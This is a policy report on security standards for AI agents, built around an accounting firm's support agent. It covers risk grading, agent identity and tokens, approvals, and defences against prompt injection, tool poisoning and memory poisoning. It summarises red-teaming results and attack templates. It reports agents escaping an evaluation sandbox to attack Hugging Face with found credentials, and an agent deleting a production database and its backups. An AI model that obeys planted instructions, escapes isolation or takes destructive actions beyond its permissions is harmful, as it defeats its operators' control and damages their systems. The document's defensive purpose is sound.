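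Even a likelihood range may be false precision for deliberate attacks on an agent that reads text from strangers. A drafter could assume that some attack will succeed and grade by severity alone, as federal agencies do under FIPS 199. The method can still use likelihood for accidents, such as wrong invoice dates, because operators can count them and they don't adapt to defences.

### Assessors who disagree and firms that grade low

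Two assessors can read the same documents and choose different levels. Jia and colleagues measured this kind of disagreement in a related task, describing AI incidents on standard cards. They used Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. People working alone reached 0.74 on a hundred cases. If they would have agreed on 40 percent of the items by chance, a kappa of 0.74 would mean they agreed on about 84 percent.

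Kappa rose to 0.89 when six language models drafted the cards and experts reviewed only those the models disagreed on. The higher kappa is useful for consistency but doesn't show that the cards became more accurate, because all six models could make the same mistake on a card and no expert would review it.

Reference cases are a better remedy because they give everyone the same examples to compare against. The European Commission included practical examples in its May draft guidelines on high-risk AI, as the AI Act requires. A grading standard for agents could describe twenty invented agents, with the level assigned to each and the reasons for it. Most should be close to the boundary between two levels, such as an agent that refunds up to €50 without approval. An agent that only drafts replies needs no example. Before publication, the committee could have several assessors grade the same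 cases independently, and rewrite the rules wherever their grades differ.

Reference cases do little to prevent dishonest grading. A firm that grades its own product usually saves money if the grade is low, and under TC260's January guide, a firm with poor security would have a particular reason to find its application harmless. China Briefing advises companies to design products "around a target tier", which may spare them costlier obligations later. The standard works as intended if a company reaches a lower tier by removing the agent's access to payments, but it produces only paperwork if the company gets there by reporting a 12 percent risk as 9 percent.

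Exemptions can also lower a system's grade. Vietnam's AI law has three risk levels, and providers classify their own systems before putting them into use, according to VnExpress' *Bộ Khoa học và Công nghệ xây dựng danh mục AI*. Under a draft decree, a system could avoid the high level if it only gives advice, or if a person with authority can independently check and reject its decisions before they take effect. The draft requires this human oversight to be real, but the provider makes the first judgement, and almost any provider can say that its customers are free to ignore the system's advice.

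The EU places more demands on providers that make a similar claim. A provider that uses the AI Act's exemption for minor tasks has self-assessment, registration and monitoring duties, according to Mondaq's *EU Commission Opens Public Discusson On Draft Guidelines Of Classification*. Registration matters most because it lets outsiders find and dispute the claim.

A security standard can require something similar without a public register. The firm would write down its estimates, the evidence for them, and why the next level up does not apply, and a named manager would sign the document. Managers would find it harder to sign a page of bad reasons than to tick a box marked "general". After an incident, an investigator could compare the reasons with what happened.

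Outside review is the strongest check but also the most expensive. According to China Briefing, intermediaries in China charge RMB 15,000 to RMB 80,000 (roughly $2,000 to $11,000) for one generative AI filing. Paying for a similar service after every change would be hard to justify for a firm whose agent sorts mail. Reviewers could instead examine all agents near the top of the scale and a random sample of the rest, with extra attention to grades just below a boundary. A regulator or certification body should choose the reviewer, since a firm that chooses its own can pick a lenient one.

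### When to grade again

Changes other than new tools can also make a grade out of date, so the standard needs to list the changes that require a new grade.

| Change | Example in the support agent | What the operator must reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The developer replaces the model behind the same product name | The likelihood of every mistake and attack |
| New tool | The firm connects the payroll | The worst result that all the tools could produce together |
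| New permission | The refund limit rises from €50 to €500 | The size of the loss and the attraction for attackers |
| New user group | The mailbox, once only for business customers, opens to the public | Who can plant instructions, and who gets hurt |

Outside news should also prompt a review of the grade, such as a published attack that works on the agent's model or an incident at another firm with a similar setup. None of these events has to change the grade. If it stays the same, as it may after a move to a better model, the operator can record the reason in a few lines.

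Under TC260's January draft guide, the operator repeats the security tests every year, and also when monitoring shows a small change in risk. After a major incident, or a marked change in the scenario, the level of intelligence or the scale of the service, the operator first tests whether the existing safeguards still work. If they don't, the application goes back to the planning stage, where grading takes place. The guide does not list new tools or permissions as triggers. An operator that connects the application to the payroll could argue that the scenario, the model and the number of customers have not changed.

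After a change, an agent's safeguards may still pass their tests even though a failure would now do ten times as much harm. The operator should therefore regrade the agent before testing it, and use the new grade to decide how much testing it needs.

A series of small changes can add up to a large one without any single change crossing the threshold for regrading. If the standard requires a new grade when a spending limit rises by more than 25 percent, a firm could raise the €50 refund limit by 20 percent six times, to €149, without ever regrading. Comparing each new version of the agent with the one last fully assessed, instead of with last month's version, prevents this.

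A new tool should stay switched off or read-only until the operator has finished the new grade. An operator must be able to withdraw a permission immediately, without paperwork, in case an agent is, for example, paying refunds to a thief. The exception is a permission that serves as a safeguard, such as access to the service that checks account numbers, because removing it could make the next refund more dangerous.

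## Requirements for an agent's identity and permissions

An operator can withdraw an agent's permissions quickly only if those permissions belong to the agent. Suppose the accounting firm had given its support agent the login of Dana, the support desk manager. If the agent sent twenty refunds to a stranger, the payment log would show Dana's name on all of them, and the firm couldn't stop the agent without locking Dana out.

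### Why an agent needs its own identity

An identity is the name other systems use for a person or program. A credential, such as a password or key, proves that identity, and authorisation is the decision about what its holder may do. When an agent uses an employee's credential, the log shows which account acted. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* points out that the log doesn't show whether the employee started the action, the agent acted for her, or the agent took an unexpected route to finish its task. The firm might therefore blame her for refunds the agent issued without her knowledge.

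People now commonly share their own passwords with agents, according to NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future*. For example, a billing agent might need only to use a mailbox and issue small refunds, but with an employee's login it can do anything that employee can, such as approve expenses and open personnel files.

A shared API key is no better, because it proves only that the caller has the key. NIST notes that teams often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Agents can find them there. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* describes an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, meant to work in isolation during a cybersecurity evaluation, set up an unauthorised channel. Some 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the agents found working Hugging Face credentials along the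 way.

A survey by the software vendor Gravitee, cited in the review *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), found that only 21.9 percent of organisations treated agents as independent identities and that 45.6 percent ran them on shared API keys.

Giving an agent an ordinary employee account would solve only part of the problem, because account management systems assume that each account belongs to one person who stays for years. An agent may exist for minutes and act for many users at once, so *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, proposes a short-lived, unique identity for each agent.

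A drafter has to specify what an agent's identity refers to. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the model, the configured agent, the running copy and the authority someone has delegated to it. The firm's nightly script may use the same model as the support agent, so permission to pay refunds can't depend on the model's name. If the firm runs ten copies of the support agent, each needs its own credential so that the firm can stop one that misbehaves. The refund limit, however, should apply to the agent as a whole, because with a separate limit of €500 a day for each copy, the firm could lose €5,000 a day.

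Kantara, an industry body for digital identity, warns of identities that remain active after the agent is retired and of "identity drift", where an agent's abilities grow but its authorisation stays the same. To prevent leftover identities, a standard can require a register that names an owner for every agent, and require the operator to cancel an agent's credentials when retiring it. Regrading the agent's risk after each change deals with identity drift.

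These rules are harder to apply to consumer agents. A shop may not be able to tell a customer from an agent that has her password, and NIST says work on credentials that bind an agent to its user is still in its early phases. A standard for companies can ban agents from using people's passwords now, but a ban for consumers would achieve little until the services they use offer an equally easy way to give an agent access.

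### One refund from request to expiry

Suppose a customer writes that the firm charged her twice and asks for €40 back. The authority to refund her comes from Dana, who has given the agent standing permission to refund up to €50 to the card used for the payment. The customer cannot authorise the refund herself.

When a copy of an agent starts, an identity service checks the machine and the software it runs on, then issues a certificate that lasts perhaps an hour. SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying programs, works this way. The certificate proves which program is calling but doesn't authorize it to make payments.

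Once the model requests the refund, the software around it asks the firm's authorisation server for a token, which is a signed electronic permit. It presents the agent's certificate and proof of Dana's permission. OAuth 2.0, a common standard for letting programs act for users, has a proposed "on-behalf-of" extension in which the token names the person and the agent separately. The token for this refund might contain:

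| Item in the token | Value | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Person whose authority the agent uses | Dana | A payment that nobody authorised |
| Program using it | Support agent, copy 7 | The agent passing as Dana |
| Service that may accept it | Payment service | Use of the token at the payroll |
| Permitted action | One refund of €40 on payment 4471, to the original card | A larger refund, or one to a stranger |
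| Public key | The partner of a private key that only copy 7 holds | Use by someone who stole the token |
| Expiry | Five minutes after issue | Use next week |

The payment service checks the token's signature and compares each item with the request. It also requires a fresh signature made with copy 7's private key, so a thief who copied the token from a log couldn't use it. Finally, it checks that nobody has already refunded payment 4471 and that the day's refunds are still below €500.

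The model doesn't need to receive any of these credentials, and if it doesn't, planted text can't make it reveal them. In a design called a token vault, a separate program holds the credentials and either makes the call to the payment service or issues a token for that one call.

Narrowing a token's permissions limits losses even more than shortening its life. If a token allowed any refund up to €50 with no daily limit, a hijacked agent making one refund a second could pay out €180,000 before the token expired after an hour, or €15,000 if it expired after five minutes. The token for payment 4471 limits the loss to €40.

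To stop the agent, the firm tells its authorisation server to issue no more tokens and cancel those in use. A protocol called CAEP sends the cancellation to other services immediately. A service that doesn't support CAEP or something similar may keep accepting a token until the token expires.

Much of this works today. According to Otsuka and colleagues, the payments company Block uses a combination of these standards in production. Some outside services accept only a permanent API key. For these, the firm can keep the key in a gateway, a small program that sits between the agent and the service and does the checking.

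### The confused deputy

In a confused deputy attack, an attacker tricks a program into using its legitimate rights for the attacker's purposes. Obsidian Security's *AI Agent Credential Management* (2026) dates the first description of the problem to 1988. In the classic case, a compiler had permission to write to a directory that also held billing records. A user told it to save its output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote records that the user was not allowed to change.

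The hostile email to the support desk works the same way, because the agent can pay refunds and the stranger who wrote the email can't. The agent's certificate and token may still be genuine, since they show only which program is calling, not whose text led to the call.

Tool connections can make this worse. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Otsuka and colleagues explain that once an agent has logged in to an MCP server, it can use every tool there, and its calls don't include a reference to the permission that justified them. The training organisation SANS therefore treats every MCP connection as a possible route for the attack unless the operator restricts the agent's credential.

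According to Biometric Update, NIST's remedy combines delegation, least privilege, a separation between policy and the agent's decisions, and access decisions made by fixed rules. Each is weak alone. For example, a fixed rule that "the support agent may pay refunds" would let the agent pay the thief every time. Delegation ties the refund to Dana's permission, which covers only the card that made the payment, so a refund to the thief's account fails the check. Least privilege limits the agent's token to one refund. Keeping the policy outside the model stops planted text from rewriting it, and ordinary software applies the policy the same way however persuasive the email is.

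Least privilege is the hardest of these to specify. NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre, asks how to establish it when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. One answer is to give the agent access only to the mail at first and add rights for each case. The authorisation server should base those rights on information the sender can't write, such as whether the customer's account shows a recent payment. If the rights depended on whether the model labelled the email "billing" or "bug", a stranger could choose them by choosing the email's words.

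Some attacks will still get through. A customer who lies about a double charge may get €40 that she doesn't deserve, because no fixed rule can judge every complaint. The rules are also less effective for code, since a token can specify which files an agent may edit but can't easily distinguish a good edit from a bad one. The concept paper also raises the problem of an agent that combines private records into an answer its user has no right to see, which would be missed if access to each record were checked separately.

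### NIST's ten tenets and China's GB/Z 185 series

Booth and three co-authors set out the ten tenets in an October post that covers both companies and consumers. Biometric Update condenses the tenets into the demands in the left-hand column below. The last column gives an assessment of how far current technology meets them, based mostly on evidence that Otsuka and colleagues collected in April.

| What the tenets demand | In the refund example | How far technology gets |
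|---|---|---|
| An accountable identity for each agent, distinct from the people and systems it works for | The certificate for copy 7 | Ready for production inside one company |
| A trail back to whoever launched the agent | The token names Dana and the agent | Works for one handover, not for a chain of agents |
| Minimal, temporary and revocable access | One refund, five minutes, cancellation on demand | Standards exist, but many services don't support them |
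| Human involvement when the stakes rise | Dana approves a refund of €4,000 | Easy to build, hard to keep meaningful |
| Permissions kept separate from what the agent decides to try | The payment service applies the limit | Good for payments, poor for code edits |
| A tamper-evident record that the agent can't alter | The payment log | Possible inside one company; no widely adopted format across companies |

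NIST concedes that current technology can't fully meet some of the tenets. Biometric Update doesn't name them, but the most likely candidate is tracing an action back through several agents.

The tenets are design advice, and a drafter can't copy them into a standard unchanged because there is no set test for whether access is "minimal". NIST's NCCoE now takes comments on a rolling basis, according to its *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and in September it outlined a demonstration with agents in software development.

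China's GB/Z 185-2026 series mainly covers connections between agents, whereas NIST's tenets mainly concern controlling what an agent can access.

China's market regulator plans to make identity codes mandatory. The codes work rather like car number plates. A code could help a stranger find out whose agent has been pestering her, which NIST's internal tokens would not. But anyone can copy a code, and it doesn't show that the agent has permission to act. A standard that requires codes should therefore also require a cryptographic key behind each one, and should still require a token like Dana's to check whether a refund is allowed. Other Chinese documents cover permissions, including the July draft guide on agent interaction and the planned mandatory standard.

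### Where existing identity standards stop

Otsuka and colleagues examined ten standards and guidance documents and rated only one, the SPIFFE family, as ready for production. Even SPIFFE establishes only an agent's identity, not what the agent may do. They rated OAuth 2.0 as partial and failed SAML, an older standard for company logins, because it assumes a person is using a browser.

The most serious gap for a drafter is in delegation across several agents. Suppose the support agent passes disputed charges to a billing contractor's agent, which passes the transfer to a third company's agent. Each handover should narrow the rights, for example from any refund up to €50 to one refund of €40. But the bank at the end of the chain receives a token from the third company and can't verify that Dana authorised anything. The companies may also describe rights in different terms, in which case software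 can't tell whether the contractor's "payments: write" is broader than Dana's "small refunds". Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed protocol that solves this, and the security section of the most ambitious draft was only a placeholder.

Within one company, a standard can avoid much of the problem for now by requiring each new agent in the chain to get a fresh token from the company's own authorisation server. Between companies, a standard could forbid an agent from passing on rights unless the operator has explicitly allowed it, as guidance from Singapore's cybersecurity agency already does.

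The review identifies four other gaps. Credentials can't show whether an agent is following its operator's intent or an attacker's. Agents are also so easy to copy that hundreds of clones can present the same identity. Checking every call uses computing power and leaves a detailed record of what a company's agents do. The fourth gap is enforcement, because staff whose agents fail a strict identity check may move them to places the company doesn't monitor. In the Gravitee survey, organisations reported 82 percent confidence that they could govern their agents, but on average they monitored or secured only 47.1 percent of them.

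Otsuka and colleagues conclude that the industry must design agent identity from first principles. NIST and most of those who commented on its concept paper would rather build on existing standards. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity work, described both positions in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. NIST has the better case for an agent like the one on the support desk, since the review itself shows that existing tools can handle identity and a single handover. The case for a new design is much stronger for long chains of agents. The intent gap is also a weak reason to wait. A password never proved a human clerk's intentions either, so companies limit what clerks can pay out.

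### When a person must approve

Human approval is permission that a person grants for a single action when the agent needs it. It suits actions that are rare, high-stakes and hard to undo. In May 2026 an agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car businesses, hit a credential mismatch during a routine task and deleted the company's production database and its backups. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports the chief executive's explanation that the agent could run deletion commands without a user's confirmation. Requiring confirmation might have saved the database, but a flat ban would have been better for the backups, since an agent has little reason to delete them in routine work.

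The payment service or authorisation server should fill in Dana's approval screen from the actual request. If the model writes the summary instead, a hijacked agent can describe a €4,000 transfer to a stranger as a €40 refund. Dana needs to see the amount, the receiving account, whether it matches the original payment, the email that started the case and whether anyone can reverse the transfer. Her approval should produce a token valid only for that payment, so that the agent can't change the amount afterwards.

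The approval prompt should also reach the user by a route the agent doesn't control, such as a phone app. Agents can use MCP to ask people for more information, and NIST warns that they may ask for passwords, which would let them impersonate the user. An approval screen should never accept a password for another service.

The evidence that people approve agents' requests by habit is mostly indirect. NIST draws a comparison with a known attack on logins, in which a thief who has a user's password sends prompts to the user's phone until the user taps "approve" to make them stop. NIST reasons that an agent that sends many requests will lead its users to do the same, and Galluzzo has warned of "consent exhaustion". The argument is plausible, but it doesn't show how often a clerk, for example, would approve an agent's request to issue a bad refund.

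An operator can measure how often an approver lets bad requests through by mixing test requests with the real ones, for example refunds to the wrong account that the payment service will never carry out. If Dana approves 6 of 20 test requests, the best estimate is that 30 percent of bad requests get past her. With so few tests, the true figure could be from about 12 to 54 percent, so the operator should combine several months of results before drawing conclusions.

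To ask for approval less often, the firm could use the "flight plans" that NIST mentions, in which a person approves a set of actions in advance. If a billing error affected 120 customers, Dana could approve one list of payments and amounts, and the gateway would block anything not on it. But she may skim a long list, and a plan doesn't help with an unexpected email. For those cases, the firm could hold large refunds for a day to give people time to cancel a mistake.

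Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone ran a trial in which AI turned contracts into rules for network access. The checks included a dry run, human approval for high-risk identity changes, a gradual rollout and tests with deliberately conflicting data, according to Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI*. The dry run is especially useful because it shows the approver what a change would do.

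### A vague requirement and a testable one

A drafter in a hurry might write: "Agents shall have an appropriate identity and only the necessary permissions, with human oversight of high-risk actions." A firm whose agent used Dana's password could claim to conform, because nothing in the sentence rules it out. A laboratory could test this version instead:

"All refunds by an agent shall pass through a gateway that the agent cannot change. The gateway shall refuse a refund unless:

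- the token names both the agent and the person whose authority it uses, and the agent has signed the request with the key named in the token
- the token is less than five minutes old and the gateway has not accepted it before
- the payment and amount match the token, and the money returns to the original card
- for refunds above €50, a named person has approved that exact payment and amount.

Within 60 seconds of the operator revoking the agent's permission, the gateway shall refuse all its refunds."

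The laboratory sends requests to the gateway without running the model. One is valid, and each of the others has a single fault, such as an expired token, a changed amount or a missing approval. The product passes if the gateway accepts the valid request, refuses all the faulty ones, and refuses an otherwise valid request sent a minute after the operator revokes the permission. The maker keeps the gateway's rules and the test results as evidence.

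A few attempts at each fault are enough to test the gateway because it follows fixed rules, whereas finding a rare failure in the model might take hundreds of emails. The laboratory should also look for other routes to the payment service, since an agent that finds an old API key in a configuration file can bypass the gateway.

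## Requirements for untrusted input, tools and memory

A gateway can stop the support agent from refunding a stranger, but it can't check whether a reply to a customer is honest or an edit to a login check is safe. Whether the model gets those actions right depends a lot on the text it receives. People outside the firm write most of that text, including emails, web pages and descriptions of outside tools.

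### Why prompt injection resists repair

According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, current agents generally have to combine the developer's instructions and the task data into one input. Developers use markers to show where the instructions end and data such as an email begins, and they train models to give the data less authority. The surrounding software can remove real markers from the data, but ordinary text that looks like a marker can still mislead a model. Training makes a model less likely to follow planted instructions but doesn't guarantee that it will ignore them.

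The support agent also can't ignore every request in an email, because handling requests is its job. A customer who lost her old card and a thief could both write "Please send the refund to my new card", and even a perfect reader couldn't tell from the email alone which of them sent it.

### How often attacks succeed

In January 2025 NIST published tests based on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated work environments from ETH Zurich. In each scenario, an agent has a legitimate task from its user and comes across text containing instructions to do something harmful, such as sending a security code to a stranger. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the harmful task.

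The agent ran on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the most resistant models. The strongest known attack worked 11 percent of the time. Testers from NIST and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of AgentDojo's office tasks to write new attacks for this model, and tried them on office tasks they had held back. The best new attack worked 81 percent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the simulated bank, travel agency and chat service, which they had not been designed for.

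The model was the same in both tests, so the low first figure mostly reflected the age of the attacks. The testers also repeated attacks on five harmful tasks 25 times each, which raised the average success rate from 57 to 80 percent. If every attempt had an independent 57 percent chance of success, 25 attempts would almost never all fail, so some attacks must have failed nearly every time while others nearly always worked. CAISI recommends reporting results for each harmful task separately, partly because running a malicious program does far more damage than sending a harmless email.

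Public competitions have since recruited many more people to attack agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues) reports 1.8 million attacks on agents running on 22 models, more than 60,000 of which succeeded. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final reply.

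Participants' attacks succeeded 8,648 times. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses that they hijacked every model at least once. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but even on Claude Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, advantages that a real attacker would often lack. They could also choose which models to attack, so the rates rank the models only roughly.

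Some attacks worked across many scenarios and models. One template, which told the model that it was inside a simulation with a control panel, succeeded with small changes in 21 of 41 scenarios and against nine models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81 percent of the time against the other models. An operator therefore can't assume its agent is safe just because nobody has studied it.

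The best models have improved since then. In December 2026 Gray Swan, which ran the competition, launched a public tracker. Attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Argon succeeded within 15 attempts only 2.3 percent of the time, compared with 94.3 percent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios.

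A model's resistance to attack also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and the rate reached 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt. Extra safeguards reduced that only to 57.1 percent. OpenAI also found GPT-5.6 harder to attack through direct messages than through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). A standard that asks developers for a success rate should therefore specify the setting, the number of attempts and whether the attacker may adapt.

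### Training, warnings and filters

The developer can train a model to resist attacks, but a larger training set isn't always better. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (2026) describes an experiment with a small model, Qwen3-4B. One automated attacker found 7,132 working attacks and another found 4,282. Researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with three unfamiliar attacks on 40 tasks that were known weak spots. The most successful attack hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 tasks and the other copy in 11.

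Forty tasks is a small sample, but training on the larger collection of attacks produced a weaker defence in three of the four setups the researchers tried. They think this happened because the attackers kept rewording a few tricks. A requirement to train on "at least 5,000 attacks" would have favoured the weaker defence here, so a standard should take into account how many different techniques the training covered.

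The researchers' own method, PIPETTE, rewards the automated attacker for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check that each action serves the user's request. Ready-made attacks on the retrained agents worked less than 0.5 percent of the time on average. Attacks rewritten over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10 percent of the 40 vulnerable tasks. The training did little harm to normal use, since the retrained Qwen3-4B completed 65 percent of ordinary tasks, up from 62 percent.

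The software house that built the support agent can't retrain a rented model, but it can add a warning to the model's instructions. The AI company Reflection tested a short one, which says that tool outputs are data and that the agent should ignore instructions in them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (Abdulhamid, Abuelsorour and colleagues, 2026) gives results for 11 models whose weights anyone can download. These five come from a version of AgentDojo with 949 attacked tasks per model:

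| Model | Hijacked without the warning | Hijacked with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 5.2% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 1.1% |

The warning had little effect on ordinary work. Across the 11 models, the share of ordinary tasks completed changed by between −5.2 and +2.0 percentage points. But Reflection used one fixed attack, a planted message that posed as the user. When Gray Swan ran an adaptive attacker against Beam in other agent software, with up to 200 tries per scenario, few attempts worked, but the attacker could still succeed at least once in most scenarios. A standard can reasonably require the warning, as long as nobody treats it as sufficient.

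A filter is a separate program that scans incoming text and removes anything that looks like an attack. In one test on Qwen3-4B, a filter called PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than PIPETTE did, but the agent behind it finished only 16 percent of its users' tasks. This is because PromptGuard discards the entire document when it flags one, including the data the agent needs.

The accounting firm could avoid most of that problem by sending flagged emails to a clerk. If the filter wrongly flagged 1 percent of the firm's 20,000 monthly emails, the clerk would have 200 extra emails to read, or about ten per working day. The standard should require the operator to measure this rate, since a filter that wrongly flagged 20 percent would leave the firm answering 4,000 emails a month by hand.

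### Limiting what an agent can do after reading

A different approach assumes that planted text will sometimes mislead the model, and limits the actions that can follow. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a design that uses two models. One plans the work from the user's request and never sees outside text. The other reads the outside text but can't call tools, and only passes back values such as an amount or a date. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each value came from, and can block an action such as sending private data to an address that came from a web page.

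CaMeL completed 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks with provable security, while an unprotected agent completed 84 percent. The proof covers the agent's actions and the flow of data but not the truth of what the agent writes, so a hostile web page could still cause it to write a false summary.

The support desk doesn't fit this design neatly, because CaMeL builds its plan from a trusted user's request, while the firm's requests arrive in emails from strangers. For simple complaints, the firm could write the plans itself. The plan for a double charge might be to look up the sender's payments, return any duplicate to the original card and send a reply. A hostile email could trigger the wrong plan, but it couldn't add a step.

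Bug reports are harder to handle because nobody can plan a repair in advance. The firm could give the repair to a second agent that never sees the email and receives only a short summary. But the summary needs a free-text field for what went wrong, and that field could contain planted instructions, so a person should still approve the release.

Simpler designs check data only as it leaves. According to Blockchain News, OpenAI's Safe Url mechanism looks for attempts to send a ChatGPT user's conversation data to a third party. The user must see and confirm exactly what would be sent, or the system blocks the transfer. OpenAI compares this to capping the refunds a support clerk can issue. The mechanism doesn't prevent bad code edits, and it works only if users read what they confirm.

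For an agent that only drafts replies, a resistant model and a warning may be enough. An agent that moves money or releases code also needs limits that still hold when the model fails. Dziemian and colleagues also call for designs that prevent untrusted input from controlling the agent, because the same attacks work on so many models. A standard could require a person's approval before an agent that has read text from outside the firm releases code or sends private records to a new address in the same task. A laboratory can test this rule without finding a successful attack. It gives the agent an outside email, uses a test program to request one of these actions directly without approval, and checks that the surrounding software blocks it.

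### Tools and add-ons

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers and extend with "skills", which are packages of instructions and sometimes code. According to Xinhua's *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks*, China's national vulnerability database recorded 111 vulnerabilities associated with OpenClaw between 14 and 28 April 2026, ranging from access control errors to critical code flaws. China's computer virus centre also found many counterfeit skills that contained Trojans, which are malicious programs disguised as useful ones.

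The figure of 111 is partly due to how many people were examining a popular product, so it doesn't show that OpenClaw is worse than less popular agents. The counterfeit skills are a separate problem, because fixing every flaw in OpenClaw would not make a malicious skill safe.

An add-on can do harm without any malicious code. The software around a model gives the model a description of each tool to help it choose between them. In an attack called tool poisoning, the publisher puts harmful instructions in that description. For example, the publisher of a currency converter might write that the agent must send the customer list before each conversion. Ox Security, which sells software security, examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that, of the agent skills Ox flagged, 26 percent contained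 prompt injection or tool poisoning, 44 percent contained instructions to send data out, and none ran code on installation. A virus scanner that checks only code would miss these attacks.

Standards can draw on several familiar safeguards for add-ons:

| Safeguard | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting before first use | Known malware and obvious planted instructions | Anything the publisher changes later |
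| Publisher's digital signature | Counterfeits and tampering on the way | A dishonest publisher |
| Pinned version, which stays fixed until the operator approves an update | Harmful updates | Harm already present in the approved version |
| Notice when the description changes | New instructions to the model | New behaviour behind the old description |

Ox's findings suggest that vetting matters most. MCP servers connect agents to tools, and 82 percent of the malicious ones were already malicious in the first version Ox saw, so pinning that version would have preserved the attack. Ox could identify a source owner for 70 percent of MCP servers, compared with 93 percent of packages on npm, a large registry of JavaScript code. Strictly requiring signatures would therefore exclude many tools, although an agent with access to payments can probably do without a tool whose owner can't be identified.

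Pinning also does little to secure a tool that runs on its publisher's own machines, as 67 percent of the servers did, because the operator can't see the code or stop it from changing. The agent's software can still save the tool description that the operator approved and check it against the current one before each use. If the description has changed at all, the tool should stay off until someone has read the new text. The publisher can also change the tool's behaviour without changing its description, so the operator should treat the tool's output as untrusted.

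A pinned version can become dangerous as it ages. An operator that pinned OpenClaw on 14 April could have missed fixes for many of the flaws recorded over the next two weeks. The standard should set a deadline for reviewing security updates, perhaps two days for a flaw that attackers are already exploiting.

### Isolation and network limits

A sandbox runs programs without access to the rest of the machine, which limits the damage when other defences fail. In the 2025 government tests, the agent could run commands in a sandbox, and one attack directed it to download and run an unknown program. Attacks of this kind often succeeded. An empty sandbox would have given the program little to steal, whereas on an employee's laptop it could have read her files and saved passwords.

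The data and logins inside a sandbox therefore matter as much as how well it is isolated. Liang Hongwei of Alibaba Cloud told Xinhua that companies lose control when employees run unregulated OpenClaw at work, and recommended running it in the cloud. Alibaba Cloud sells that service, but the advice makes sense because a hijacked agent on a rented machine can't reach the employee's laptop. But if the login for the employee's mailbox is stored on the rented machine, the attacker can still get into it.

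Network limits work best as a short list of permitted addresses. The support agent needs only the mail server, the payment service and the firm's code store, so the firm can block everything else. The list also has to specify which accounts the agent can send data to. If it permits all of a public file-sharing service, an attacker can open an account there and receive the customer list. Email is harder to restrict because the agent has to write to strangers, but the firm can at least stop the agent from attaching files or including other customers' records.

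An agent without web access can't look up how to fix an unfamiliar error. The firm could have a separate agent, with no private data and no ability to edit code, search the web and return what it finds. The results would still be untrusted text, but the search could no longer leak private data.

The operator's description of a sandbox is weak evidence that it works. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated. A laboratory should test the sandbox by running a program inside it that tries to reach unlisted addresses, read files outside the sandbox and contact other copies of the agent. The sandbox passes if every attempt fails, and the log should show each attempt.

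### Memory and China's proposed data standard

Text planted by an attacker normally stops being dangerous when the task ends, but if the agent saves it to long-term memory, it can take effect weeks later. For example, an agent might save a false refund policy from a hostile email as a useful note, then apply it when an honest customer asks for a refund. Anyone reviewing that refund will not see the email that caused it.

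TC260's data security group introduced a proposed standard in April 2026 that covers such notes. It would apply to organisations that design, build, deploy or run agents, and would cover data from collection to deletion. SESEC sets out its four principles:

| Principle | What it demands | In the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime validation | Checks on authorisation and data minimisation whenever the agent retrieves data, calls a tool or writes to long-term memory | The software checks a note before saving it |
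| Zero-trust boundaries | Access only to listed resources, and no more context than a task needs | The payment service receives a payment number, not the whole complaint |
| Penetrating control and data tracing | The same protection for summaries, tags and other derived data as for the original | A restriction on a customer's email also applies to the agent's summary of it |
| Scenario-based intervention | Stronger controls for critical infrastructure, state bodies and high-risk automated operations, with double human verification where necessary | Two people confirm a software release to a power company |

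The principles deal mainly with whether the agent may hold and use data. A false refund policy could pass such a check because it contains no personal information and the agent has permission to save notes. Checking text before the agent saves it to memory would help more if the check also considered who supplied the text. The standard could then forbid an agent from saving a rule about payments when its only source is a customer.

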